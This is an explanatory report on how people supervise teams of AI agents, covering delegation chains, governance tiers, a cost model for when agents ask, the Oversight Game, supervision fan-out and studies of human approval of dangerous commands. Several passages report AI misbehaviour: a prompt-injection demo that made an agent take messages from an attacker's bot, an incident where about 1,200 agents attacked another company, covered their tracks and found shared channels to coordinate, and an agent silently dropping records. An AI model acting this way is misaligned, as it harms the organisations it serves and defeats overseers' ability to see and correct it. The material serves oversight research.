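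Information also has to come back up the chain. An agent at the top often cannot watch an agent two levels down, so Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the one directly below it and sign a report. The agent at the top then relies on the middle agent's ability to check. They also propose that agents delegate only work whose result somebody can verify, and split a task further until that is possible. For example, "move the addresses" is hard to verify, but it is easy to check that the new table has as many addresses as the old one. In long chains they add firebreaks, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or halt and ask the person to renew its authority. This is a design proposal and does not establish how well such chains work in practice.

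### When the agents belong to different organisations

The shop can impose these rules because it governs all four agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Who can still intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | That organisation can stop any agent, withdraw its permissions or roll back its work |
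| Federated governance | Several organisations accept shared rules, as in an online marketplace | Each organisation can stop its own agents, and the shared framework can delay transactions or suspend participants |
| Open environments | No common authority exists | Each organisation can stop only its own agents or refuse to deal with others |

A single outside agent can change the tier. If a customer sends her own AI agent to update an address through the shop's service agent, the shop no longer governs every agent involved. The arrangement is federated if the shop knows who she is and can rely on her to follow its terms of use, and an open environment otherwise.

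Under singular governance, the organisation already has the authority to intervene, so the main obstacles are speed and volume. In a federated system, an organisation also cannot reverse on its own an action that has already taken effect with another party. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose agent is buying server hardware in a marketplace. The company authorises the agent to spend $20,000, realises a few days later that the limit should have been $10,000, and corrects its records. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and closes the deal above the new limit. Because the seller's agent has accepted, the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

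The buyer could have prevented this by having its agent confirm its authority just before committing. The marketplace could also have helped by requiring a cooling-off period before transactions clear. For faster-moving problems, such as many agents switching supplier at once and driving prices up and down, Reid and colleagues suggest automatic circuit breakers that pause trading. These have to be part of the shared infrastructure, because no participant can see the whole pattern or halt the others.

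In an open environment, nobody can make a stranger's agent stop. An organisation can restrict what its own agents can do, treat every counterparty as untrusted, limit how much it risks with any one, and withdraw. It can also join voluntary schemes, such as shared registries of agents' identities, but these cover only the agents whose operators take part, and much of this infrastructure is still immature.

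An organisation may change tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers at Zenity Labs planted instructions that made an agent open a new chat channel and take messages through it from an attacker's bot. Restricting an agent to a list of approved services guards against this. The tiers show who has the authority to step in, but not whether anyone will do so in time. Agents can complete a deal before a person has read the first message.

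### When should an agent ask?

In every tier, an organisation can at least influence how often its own agents stop to ask a person. Agents that never ask will sometimes do harm the person would have prevented, but answering questions about everything takes up much of the time the agents were supposed to save.

Consider one action. Let *p* be the chance that it is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, *d* the chance that the person catches the harm when the agent asks, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the harm gets through only when she misses it, so the expected cost is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, plus *c* for the interruption. Asking is cheaper when

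*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an agent's command has a 2% chance of damaging records that would cost $500 to restore, and asking a developer to approve it takes $4 of her time. If she always catches a harmful command, asking saves 2% × $500 = $10 on average, more than the $4 it costs. If she catches only 14% of them, asking saves $1.40, and it is cheaper to let the agent act without approval. The break-even catch rate is 40%. Weak human review is a realistic worry, since an automated check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in Anthropic's testing, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

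At a 14% catch rate, asking can still save more than it costs if the agent asks selectively. About two of every 100 such commands are harmful. Asking about all 100 costs $400 and saves $140. If the harmful ones are all among ten commands that delete something, asking about only those ten costs $40 and saves the same $140.

The size of the loss matters just as much. With the same 2% risk and 14% catch rate, asking pays once the potential loss exceeds about $1,430, so an agent should ask before an irreversible action that could cause a large loss, even if the reviewer misses most mistakes. The shop can also make asking unnecessary by having the worker use a copy. If a mistake then costs $50 of repeated work, even a perfect reviewer saves only $1 per question.

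The four quantities affect one another, although the formula treats them as separate. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start to approve them without proper checks. The catch rate therefore falls when agents ask too often. When several agents send requests to the same person, one agent's trivial requests can make her more likely to miss another's important one. Tomašev and colleagues recommend letting routine actions through and requiring more of the person, such as a written justification, when uncertainty is high.

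Someone also has to estimate the chance of harm, which changes as the work goes on. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 163 sessions of coding agents and 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents face competing objectives and constraints. In both datasets, a statistical model predicted an agent's later errors better when it included the agent's earlier ones. This suggests that an agent that has already misreported a file should have to ask for permission more often afterwards. The analysis is exploratory, and the labels for the coding errors are provisional.

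Yan and colleagues used simulations to study when a person should take over from an AI system and when to hand control back. Switching control based on recent errors worked better than leaving either the person or the AI system in charge throughout. However, they assumed that human checking makes one error less likely to lead to the next, and they modelled only one person supervising one AI controller.

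### The Oversight Game

The calculation works when somebody imposes a rule, such as "ask before deleting". But often the agent's own output determines whether it asks, and the person chooses whether to check properly. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a two-player game. It leaves the underlying agent unchanged and adds a layer around it. At each step the agent proposes an action, and the layer either plays (goes ahead) or asks. At the same time, the person either trusts or oversees.

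| | The person trusts | The person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent plays** | The proposed action happens | The proposed action happens |
| **The agent asks** | The proposed action happens | The person can let it through, replace it or shut the agent down |

The person can influence the action in only one of the four cases, when the agent asks and she does not just trust it. If the agent asks and she trusts it, the action goes ahead unexamined, much as when someone clicks "approve" without reading. If the agent acts without asking, she cannot stop it even if she is watching. Overman and Bayati deliberately leave out an override, to model situations where forced intervention is infeasible or too costly. The developer, who can interrupt, has more control than the person in the game, whose influence depends on the agent asking.

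Their main theorem is that, under two assumptions, an agent that improves its own score by acting instead of asking at some step cannot make the person worse off by doing so.

The first assumption is that the game is a Markov potential game. This means that one shared quantity, Φ, tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player changes strategy and the other does not, the first player's expected total score changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Each player's score is then Φ plus a remainder that the player's own strategy cannot affect:

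- agent's score = Φ + a remainder that depends only on the person's strategy
- person's score = Φ + a remainder that depends only on the agent's strategy

The second, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, is that the person's remainder does not fall when the agent acts instead of asking, which means she gets no separate benefit from being asked.

To prove this, suppose the agent switches from asking to acting and its score does not fall. The person's strategy has not changed, so neither has the agent's remainder. Φ therefore cannot have fallen. By the second assumption, the person's remainder has not fallen either. Her score is the sum of Φ and her remainder, so it has not fallen.

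If the ask-burden assumption fails, the person can end up worse off. Suppose Φ rises by 3 when the database worker stops asking questions, but the developer's remainder falls by 5 because she used those questions to keep track of the migration. She is worse off by 2, although the agent's score has improved. The assumption is doubtful for people who supervise agents largely by answering their questions.

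The potential-game assumption is also demanding. The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the two players the same score, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. Anything that raises the agent's score then raises the person's, and the theorem holds almost by definition. Overman and Bayati present the assumptions as specifications for a designer to meet, which requires listing the unsafe actions in each situation beforehand. The developer could have listed "delete customer records" but may not have thought of "skip addresses in an unusual format".

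Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker guarantee for players whose scores differ slightly. If each player's score at any step contains a private part of at most κ, the person can lose no more than 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ measures how much the next step counts compared with the present one. In their first experiment γ was 0.99, so the limit was 400κ. With γ this high, the guarantee allows a large loss even when the scores differ only slightly, although the actual loss may be much smaller.

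In that experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to cross a simulated grid, then put lava on its usual route and trained the two players to handle the danger. The simulated person could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, while the players' intervention rates fell from about 50% to 28%.

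The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant receives an ambiguous request, such as to place a trade without being told the amount. One copy of a language model learned to play the assistant, and another learned to play the human. At risky steps, the assistant asked 99.4% of the time and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, those rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

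The models had learned when to coordinate, but the scenarios guaranteed that oversight prevented a violation whenever the agent asked and the simulated human looked, which makes the catch rate in the earlier calculation 100%. With a real person who catches 14%, asking at nearly every risky step might not be worthwhile. The game also has only two players. Overman and Bayati think it could extend to more agents but have not worked this out.

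### How people divide control in practice

People supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzes millions of interactions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full auto-approval, meaning they approved no actions by hand, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

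More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic also gives other possible reasons. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and the default settings at the time steered new users towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to have trusted the tool from the start. Even they interrupted only about one turn in ten, and the data do not show how many of the other turns they should have stopped.

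Agents also limit their own independence by asking users for clarification. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. This is consistent with the idea that an agent should ask more when the risk of error is higher. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

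The most common reason for these stops, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only 11% were requests for approval or confirmation before an action, which resemble the "ask" in the Oversight Game. When users interrupted, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Much of the exchange was therefore about how to do the work, which a person who only approves or rejects actions would miss. Claude classified these reasons because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions.

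Anthropic also looked at agents built by its customers, this time analyzing individual tool calls, which are single uses of a tool, such as running a command. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, since Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of all the actions appeared to be irreversible, so reviewing actions afterwards could work in most cases, though one irreversible action can matter more than many harmless ones.

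The data provide little evidence about teams of agents. The Claude Code figures combine all interactive use, with and without subagents, so they do not show whether people approve or interrupt differently when several agents are working. The figures for customers' agents cover individual tool calls, which the researchers could not link into whole sessions.

The study also predates a change in Claude Code's default settings. In February, new users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. In August, Anthropic announced that an automated check, which allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, would become the default on most of its plans. A session without manual approval may now reflect the default more than a user's growing trust.

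## How many agents can one person supervise?

The shop's three workers do not need the developer all the time, so she could perhaps run more of them. Engineers asked how many robots one person could supervise long before coding agents existed. They measured this as fan-out, the number of agents or robots that one person can keep working effectively at once.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can work alone before it stops or its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get the agent working properly again.

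Suppose she has just finished with one agent and leaves it to run. She has NT minutes before it needs her again. Each of the other agents takes IT minutes, so she can attend to NT / IT of them in the meantime. Counting the first agent as well,

fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

If each agent runs alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one person can supervise 12 / 3 + 1 = 5 agents, a number called the fan-out. After attending to one agent, the supervisor has 12 minutes to give the other four 3 minutes each before the first needs attention again.

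Some researchers drop the "+ 1" because they measure a different interval. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drones through a mixed-reality display, divides the average time between the interactions a drone requires by the average length of an interaction. In the example, each agent needs the person for 3 minutes every 15 minutes, so the result is again 15 / 3 = 5.

Experiments show that the number of agents one person can supervise varies with the task and the machine. Olsen and Wood had people assign goals to simulated robots in a search task and found diminishing returns beyond about eight robots, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). They suspected that the plateau depended heavily on the task, and the crowdsourced experiments later found some tasks with no plateau. *Plan or not* (2014) measured how much of a person's time a robot took in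 a search-and-rescue task. The fan-out, or number of robots one person could operate at once, was 1.66 with a robot that could not plan and 2.30 with one that could. This corresponds to about 60% of the person's time for the first robot and 43% for the second.

### Waiting

With five of the agents in the example, the person has no spare time. If one of them takes 5 minutes instead of 3, the next has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell, who studied operators controlling several unmanned aircraft, added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

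fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

An agent may wait because the person is dealing with another one or because she has not noticed that it needs attention. If the waits total 3 minutes per interaction, the fan-out falls to 12 / (3 + 3) + 1 = 3.

A three-minute wait is realistic. If running times and interaction times both vary randomly around their averages, as simple queueing models assume, each of the five agents waits 3.7 minutes on average. Together they complete about 16 rounds of work an hour, compared with 20 if their requests never overlapped. Three agents would complete 11. The fourth and fifth agents therefore still add output, though less than the simple formula predicts, so the corrected fan-out of 3 is not a limit on output.

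Averages can hide this problem. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, estimated the load of supervising ten robots from the operator time that one needed. The operator would be busy only 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but the study notes that such averages put no limit on how many alerts arrive together or how long a robot waits for help.

### Why the formula fits language-model agents badly

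The formula assumes that every agent runs for the same time and needs the same amount of attention, but the developer's workers differ. Suppose the coding worker runs for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of her attention, the testing worker runs for 12 and needs 3, and the database worker runs for 6 and needs 4. They take up 10%, 20% and 40% of her time, or 70% in total. *FleetScape* handles unequal interactions by averaging them according to how often each occurs. This gives a usable total but would hide that the database worker takes more of her attention than the other two combined.

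The formula also treats agents as independent. The testing worker cannot test the feature until the coding worker has finished it, so adding a fourth agent might not speed up the release. One agent's question can also involve the others. If the developer tells the database worker to rename a column, she has to make sure the coding worker gets the new name, so one interaction becomes two.

A supervisor also needs time to recover the context. *FleetScape* allows a pilot 5 seconds to take in the situation before flying a drone by hand. A developer who returns to an agent after a quarter of an hour has to remember what she asked for, find out what it has done and work out why it stopped. If that adds 2 minutes to the 3 in the first example, the fan-out drops from 5 to 3.4, before counting any waiting. With more agents, more has happened since she last looked at each one, so interaction time probably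 rises with the size of the team, but the formula treats it as constant.

Neglect time is harder to measure for an AI agent than for a robot. When a robot gets stuck against a wall, its operator can see that it has stopped making progress. The database worker kept filling a tidy new table while dropping addresses. By definition its neglect time had run out, although nothing on the developer's screen had changed.

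Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe a similar strain on military operators. Because agents are opaque, adapt and delegate to one another, operators understand the system less well, have less time to intervene and carry a heavier load. They leave open how well operators can supervise agents under this strain, because answering that question would require experiments with human subjects.

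### One person and a hundred robots

Robotics also offers evidence that one person can supervise far more than eight machines. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called OFFSET, in which teams tested swarms of ground vehicles and drones at military training sites built like towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

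Their evidence comes from the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, where the team's two trained commanders took shifts. The commander on duty could not see the robots directly and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the site. The robots looked for printed markers that stood for people, explosives and pieces of intelligence.

The commander mostly worked with groups of robots. A typical command was to survey the outside of a building, and software then picked nearby vehicles with the right cameras. The robots planned their own routes, and another drone could take over when one had a low battery. The team had also written mission plans in advance and refined them in simulation. Engineers.scot (2024) reports that Adams compared the job to a quarterback picking a play and making minor adjustments.

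Group commands can raise fan-out by reducing the time a person spends on each robot. A one-minute command that starts twenty robots takes 3 seconds per robot. The commander then attends to groups, and one of the team's pictures of a mission display shows six of them. A person who supervises a hundred robots this way may be following about as many things at once as Olsen and Wood's participants did.

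An algorithm estimated the commander's workload by combining cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical load, and classified 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload. Adams and colleagues also report that the commanders crossed the overload threshold frequently. The share of overload estimates can still be low because the episodes lasted "just for a few minutes at a time", as Adams puts it in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*.

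A low average is only partly reassuring, because overload probably comes when many things happen together, which is also when a missed signal may do the most harm. The commanders completed their missions, but that doesn't show how much they missed. There were only two of them, and the team that built the system evaluated it. Longer shifts might also be harder. In *From One to Many* (2024), an experiment with smaller robots, people found a task more difficult as the number of active robots grew, particularly in longer sessions.

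The robots in a group were also largely interchangeable and had the same tactic, so a commander could learn a lot from one label on a display. Coding agents usually have different jobs, so a developer who sees "Six workers running" learns almost nothing about whether any of them is doing the right thing.

### Developers with several coding sessions

The closest evidence on language-model agents comes from *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which studied developers at Microsoft. Each developer ran several independent coding sessions and divided the work among them, which is the orchestrator's job in the shop.

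In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people with extensive experience of working this way, including software engineers, researchers and PhD interns. Most ran two to four sessions at a time, and eight of the 14 usually ran three. The most sessions each person had run on their own screens ranged from three to eight. One developer also described sending small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

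The developers typically opened another session because they were waiting for the first one. All 14 said that keeping track of the sessions took effort, and one couldn't remember what they had told the agent in another window. The signals the developers most often missed were errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response. Agents sat idle because nobody had noticed they had stopped. This is one of the two kinds of waiting that Cummings and Mitchell added to the formula.

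Dependencies also caused trouble. Eleven of the 14 split up code and tasks so that agents would not change one another's work. One found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another would have.

In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou, a chief executive, describes running between five and twenty agents on a busy day, mostly on marketing, sales and other tasks besides code. Each agent returns for a decision after a couple of minutes, so with twenty agents, Danjou would face a decision about every six seconds if each one were answered at once. Danjou writes that three or four agents are pleasant, but that going beyond a personal limit leads to lost threads, shallow thinking and sales emails approved without a proper reading. This is one person's experience, though it is consistent with the arithmetic.

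Long and colleagues then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to reduce the effort. Its planning page shows which tasks depend on each other or change the same file, and suggests which agent should do what. A logger records each session and writes summaries. A dashboard shows every agent's status and flags those that have finished, stalled, hit an error or asked a question.

In August 2026, 16 developers tried ParallelPilot, most of them fairly new to running sessions in parallel. Each had 20 minutes to complete six tickets (small programming tasks) with it and another 20 minutes to complete a different six without it. The researchers varied the order of the two conditions and which project was paired with each.

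| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking the agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed them (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

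Throughput rose by 63%, and the developers supervised about one more agent at their busiest. The last two rows show no statistically significant change. The study had 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in control, but any such gain was much smaller than the gain in noticing what the agents needed.

The interviews suggest two reasons. A developer who learns that an agent has stalled still has to understand its work before she can correct it. The tool also took over some of the checking that had kept developers familiar with the code, and one developer described this as giving up an internal picture of the work. When Long and colleagues asked which condition made the output easier to verify, nine of the 16 saw no difference.

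The same gap would affect the shop. Long and colleagues illustrate the dashboard with an agent whose card turns yellow and blinks when it stops to ask whether it should skip a record or fail the whole import. The shop's database worker never asked a question, so its card would have stayed blue, the color for "running".

The experiment also left out much of the work of supervision. The developers did not have to review or merge code, so the 63% measures how fast they and their agents produced work and excludes the effort of checking it. Twenty minutes is too short for anyone to forget much, so the study may understate the effort of recovering context. Because the developers tried the whole tool at once, it is unclear how much each part contributed. On the other hand, a limit of six tickets may have held back the fastest developers, which would understate the gain.

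### Reading speed

Developers cannot check everything coding agents write by reading it as it appears, because one agent writing continuously is six to nine times faster than a person reads, and three agents are around 19 to 26 times faster. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produce 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second, where a token is a word or a piece of one. An adult reads English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, or roughly 5.3 tokens a second.

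Agents do not write continuously, because they also wait for tests and other tools, but they still produce a lot of text. According to an Anthropic figure that Long and colleagues quote, one user request leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Reading 3,200 words at ordinary speed takes more than 13 minutes. If the supervisor had to read that much every 12 minutes for the agent in the first example, the fan-out would be below 2.

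Much of the output is code, which most people read more slowly than prose, but a supervisor doesn't have to read all of it. Nobody needs to see every command in a migration if a reliable count shows that all the addresses arrived. The reading-speed comparison therefore rules out supervising agents by reading everything they produce. The limit on other methods depends on how well a short check or summary can replace the full trace.

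### Requisite variety

Some authors argue that the limit on unaided supervision follows from a general law, the law of requisite variety. Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations), formulated it in the 1950s. Under this law, a regulator can keep an outcome steady only if it has enough different responses for the different disturbances it meets. For example, if a machine can break in three ways that need three different repairs, a mechanic who knows only two of them will sometimes fail.

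Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply this to companies that run AI agents. The variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their autonomy, while a person's capacity stays the same. They conclude that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". Their first formula is

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O).

H(A) is the uncertainty about what the agents will do, H(O) is the variety of the overseer's responses, and H(A | O) is the uncertainty about the agents that remains once the overseer's response is known.

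This formula cannot support the conclusion, because every overseer satisfies it. The right-hand side is the amount that the overseer's response reveals about the agents' behaviour, which can never exceed the variety of the overseer's responses. If a developer approves everything, her responses have no variety, so H(O) is 0. Her approval reveals nothing about the agents, so the right-hand side is also 0 and the condition holds. A formula closer to Ashby's law would subtract the variation in outcomes that the shop tolerates. If a migration can fail in eight equally likely ways, each needing its own repair, and the shop tolerates no failures, the developer needs eight repairs.

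Their second formula is more useful. It multiplies human variety by G, the help that a person gets from summaries, automated triage and reports of exceptions only:

human variety × G ≥ agents' variety.

Telukunta and colleagues would block a deployment unless this holds at the busiest moment, since an average can look fine while people are overwhelmed. They also point out that a company that makes it easier to launch agents will end up with more than it can oversee unless it also increases G. Four agents form 6 pairs that could affect one another, and twenty form 190.

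Whether human oversight must fail without such help depends on which differences count as variety. The coding worker could write the address feature in thousands of acceptable ways, and she should accept any of them. The database worker could ruin its copy of the records in thousands of ways, and she can discard the copy in every case. She can therefore handle a huge range of behaviour with two responses and one reliable check. The law is much harder to satisfy when each failure needs a different repair, as when agents work directly on live records or send emails to customers.

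The formula also treats G as a simple multiplier, although a summary works by removing detail. A shorter summary that keeps the address count would help the developer more than a longer one that omits it. OFFSET shows that one person can supervise many agents with well-designed help, but it doesn't show what happens without help, because its commanders had a lot of it. The formula doesn't give a maximum number of agents either, since someone would first have to measure the two varieties and G in common units.

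### Should there be a limit on the size of a swarm?

If people can follow only a handful of agents, larger groups run with no one following them, so a government might ban large swarms and cap teams at fewer than ten agents. Olsen and Wood's plateau and the habits of the developers at Microsoft would support a cap in that range. Telukunta and colleagues instead recommend having people read summaries and deal only with exceptions, so that each person can supervise more agents.

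Fears about swarms grew after an incident in the summer of 2026. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents divided up the work of attacking another AI company, Hugging Face, and covering their tracks, according to CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*. The agents were running in a test with their usual safeguards removed. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* argues that defence establishments should act before swarms like this enter military chains of command, because agents can coordinate faster than existing oversight can respond.

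The incident supports concern about scale, but it also shows a weakness in capping the number of agents. War on the Rocks recounts that successive generations of agents found shared infrastructure through which they could communicate. A limit of ten agents per team would not have covered separate agents that became connected during the work. An effective limit would have to apply to all agents that can reach one another, which would make it harder to count the agents and enforce the limit.

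A cap also has a downside, though people disagree about how large it is. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel speeds up work, but that the gains on harder problems often diminish very quickly. If so, a cap would mainly slow work down. However, many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, and a strict cap might have prevented it.

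Exception reports extend a person's reach only if something recognises the exception, and the shop's worker did not treat a skipped address as one. An AI monitor might recognise it if it checks the work independently, but the person would still have to judge the cases it passes on, and people often miss errors that are in front of them. Reid and colleagues identify two pressures on human oversight: the volume of agents' activity, and reasoning spread over so many handoffs that people struggle to follow it. Exception reports reduce the volume but do not make the reasoning easier to follow.

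Tomašev and colleagues compare the problem to span of control, the number of workers that one manager can manage effectively. Research on organisations has found that this number depends on the goal and the field. They want to know how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The OFFSET team measured workload and the ParallelPilot study measured completed tickets, so neither provides that error rate. The acceptable rate also differs from task to task. The developer might reasonably run twenty agents that only search the shop's code, but no more than one that can change live customer records.

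## Do people catch agents' mistakes?

The 14% catch rate used earlier to calculate when an agent should ask for approval comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Like most research on this question, it concerns people who oversee one agent at a time.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

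Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
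| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the classifier together stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but at their usual rate they would have caught about 16. Six is a small number, but it suggests that the commands the classifier missed often looked harmless to people too. A second reviewer helps most when she notices different things, and the testers had little chance to do so because they did not know the project. A developer who knows that a table is the shop's only copy of its addresses might refuse a command that looks routine to others.

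The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. If the testers who reached 50 prompts also clicked fastest, that difference would explain part of the drop. Fatigue is still the more natural explanation, because it matches how people describe their own habits.

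Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result in an announcement that the classifier would become the default, so it had an interest in people scoring low. The testers were not protecting their own code, which probably made them less careful than a developer would be. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake may look ordinary. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%.

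The true rate for working developers could therefore be well above 13.6%, though it would have to be about three times that figure to reach the 40% break-even rate in the earlier example.

### Why people approve commands but reject plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before it starts, according to Anthropic. Most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too, so the 97% is not proof of carelessness. Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous and people catch 14% of those. At a 97% approval rate, they would refuse 300 of 10,000 prompts, but only 14 of those refusals would stop a dangerous command.

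The 39% is not a catch rate either, because a developer may reject a sound plan when she prefers another approach. Still, the gap suggests that people look harder at plans than at commands, which would make sense. A plan comes at a natural pause, in ordinary language, and the developer can compare it with what she wanted. A command interrupts her, often in a notation that takes effort to read, and she has to predict what it will do.

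Developers' accounts of when they step in fit this explanation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Just over half intervened because the agent chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, or changed more than they had requested. Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

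The shop's developer would probably stop an orchestrator that set out to redesign the whole checkout page, because she knows she never asked for it. But knowing what she asked for doesn't help her tell whether a particular command will discard badly formatted addresses, because that depends on the database.

### Approval fatigue

Researchers who study permission prompts use the term "approval fatigue" for what Tomašev and colleagues call alarm fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, participants said they grew less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short on time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or haste, and a company that takes it as a sign of growing trust could loosen an agent's permissions for the wrong reason.

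People miss agents' mistakes partly because they get too many prompts and partly because the prompts contain too little information. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to files, problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without prompting, accepting the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give them enough information, because it displayed a command instead of what the command would do to their files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so a user can't tell from the command alone whether it is safe.

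Many people turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. These users don't catch mistakes in many of the agent's commands because they never see those commands.

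Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still approve other actions without close review. Wu and colleagues compared the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote with the 97 who did not. Among the careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Someone can read every line of the shop's new code and still approve the command that alters its database, a change that doesn't appear in the code.

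Developers who knew about the risks tended to be less careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to check actions less.

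Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets or changes to live systems without careful review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. They recommend that agents preview which files an action will touch and what it will change, though nobody they surveyed tried such a preview.

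The survey relies on self-reported habits and cannot show cause and effect. Approving a familiar, low-risk command without checking it closely can also be sensible. But unlike Anthropic's experiment, the survey covers people working on their own projects, and its results are consistent with the experiment's.

### When people caught more

People have done much better in a different setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were part of the job, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

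Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven and allowed 94% of the actions that the job required. They could therefore tell the two kinds apart, an ability that Anthropic's figures do not measure.

Several things might explain the difference between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the data involved, so participants did not have to work out what a command would do. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third deserved a refusal, so participants had more reason to expect a dangerous action than a tester who has seen fifty harmless commands. The two studies also count different things. Some of the seven actions were hardly harmful, and 88% of these participants approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, while only 21% let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling.

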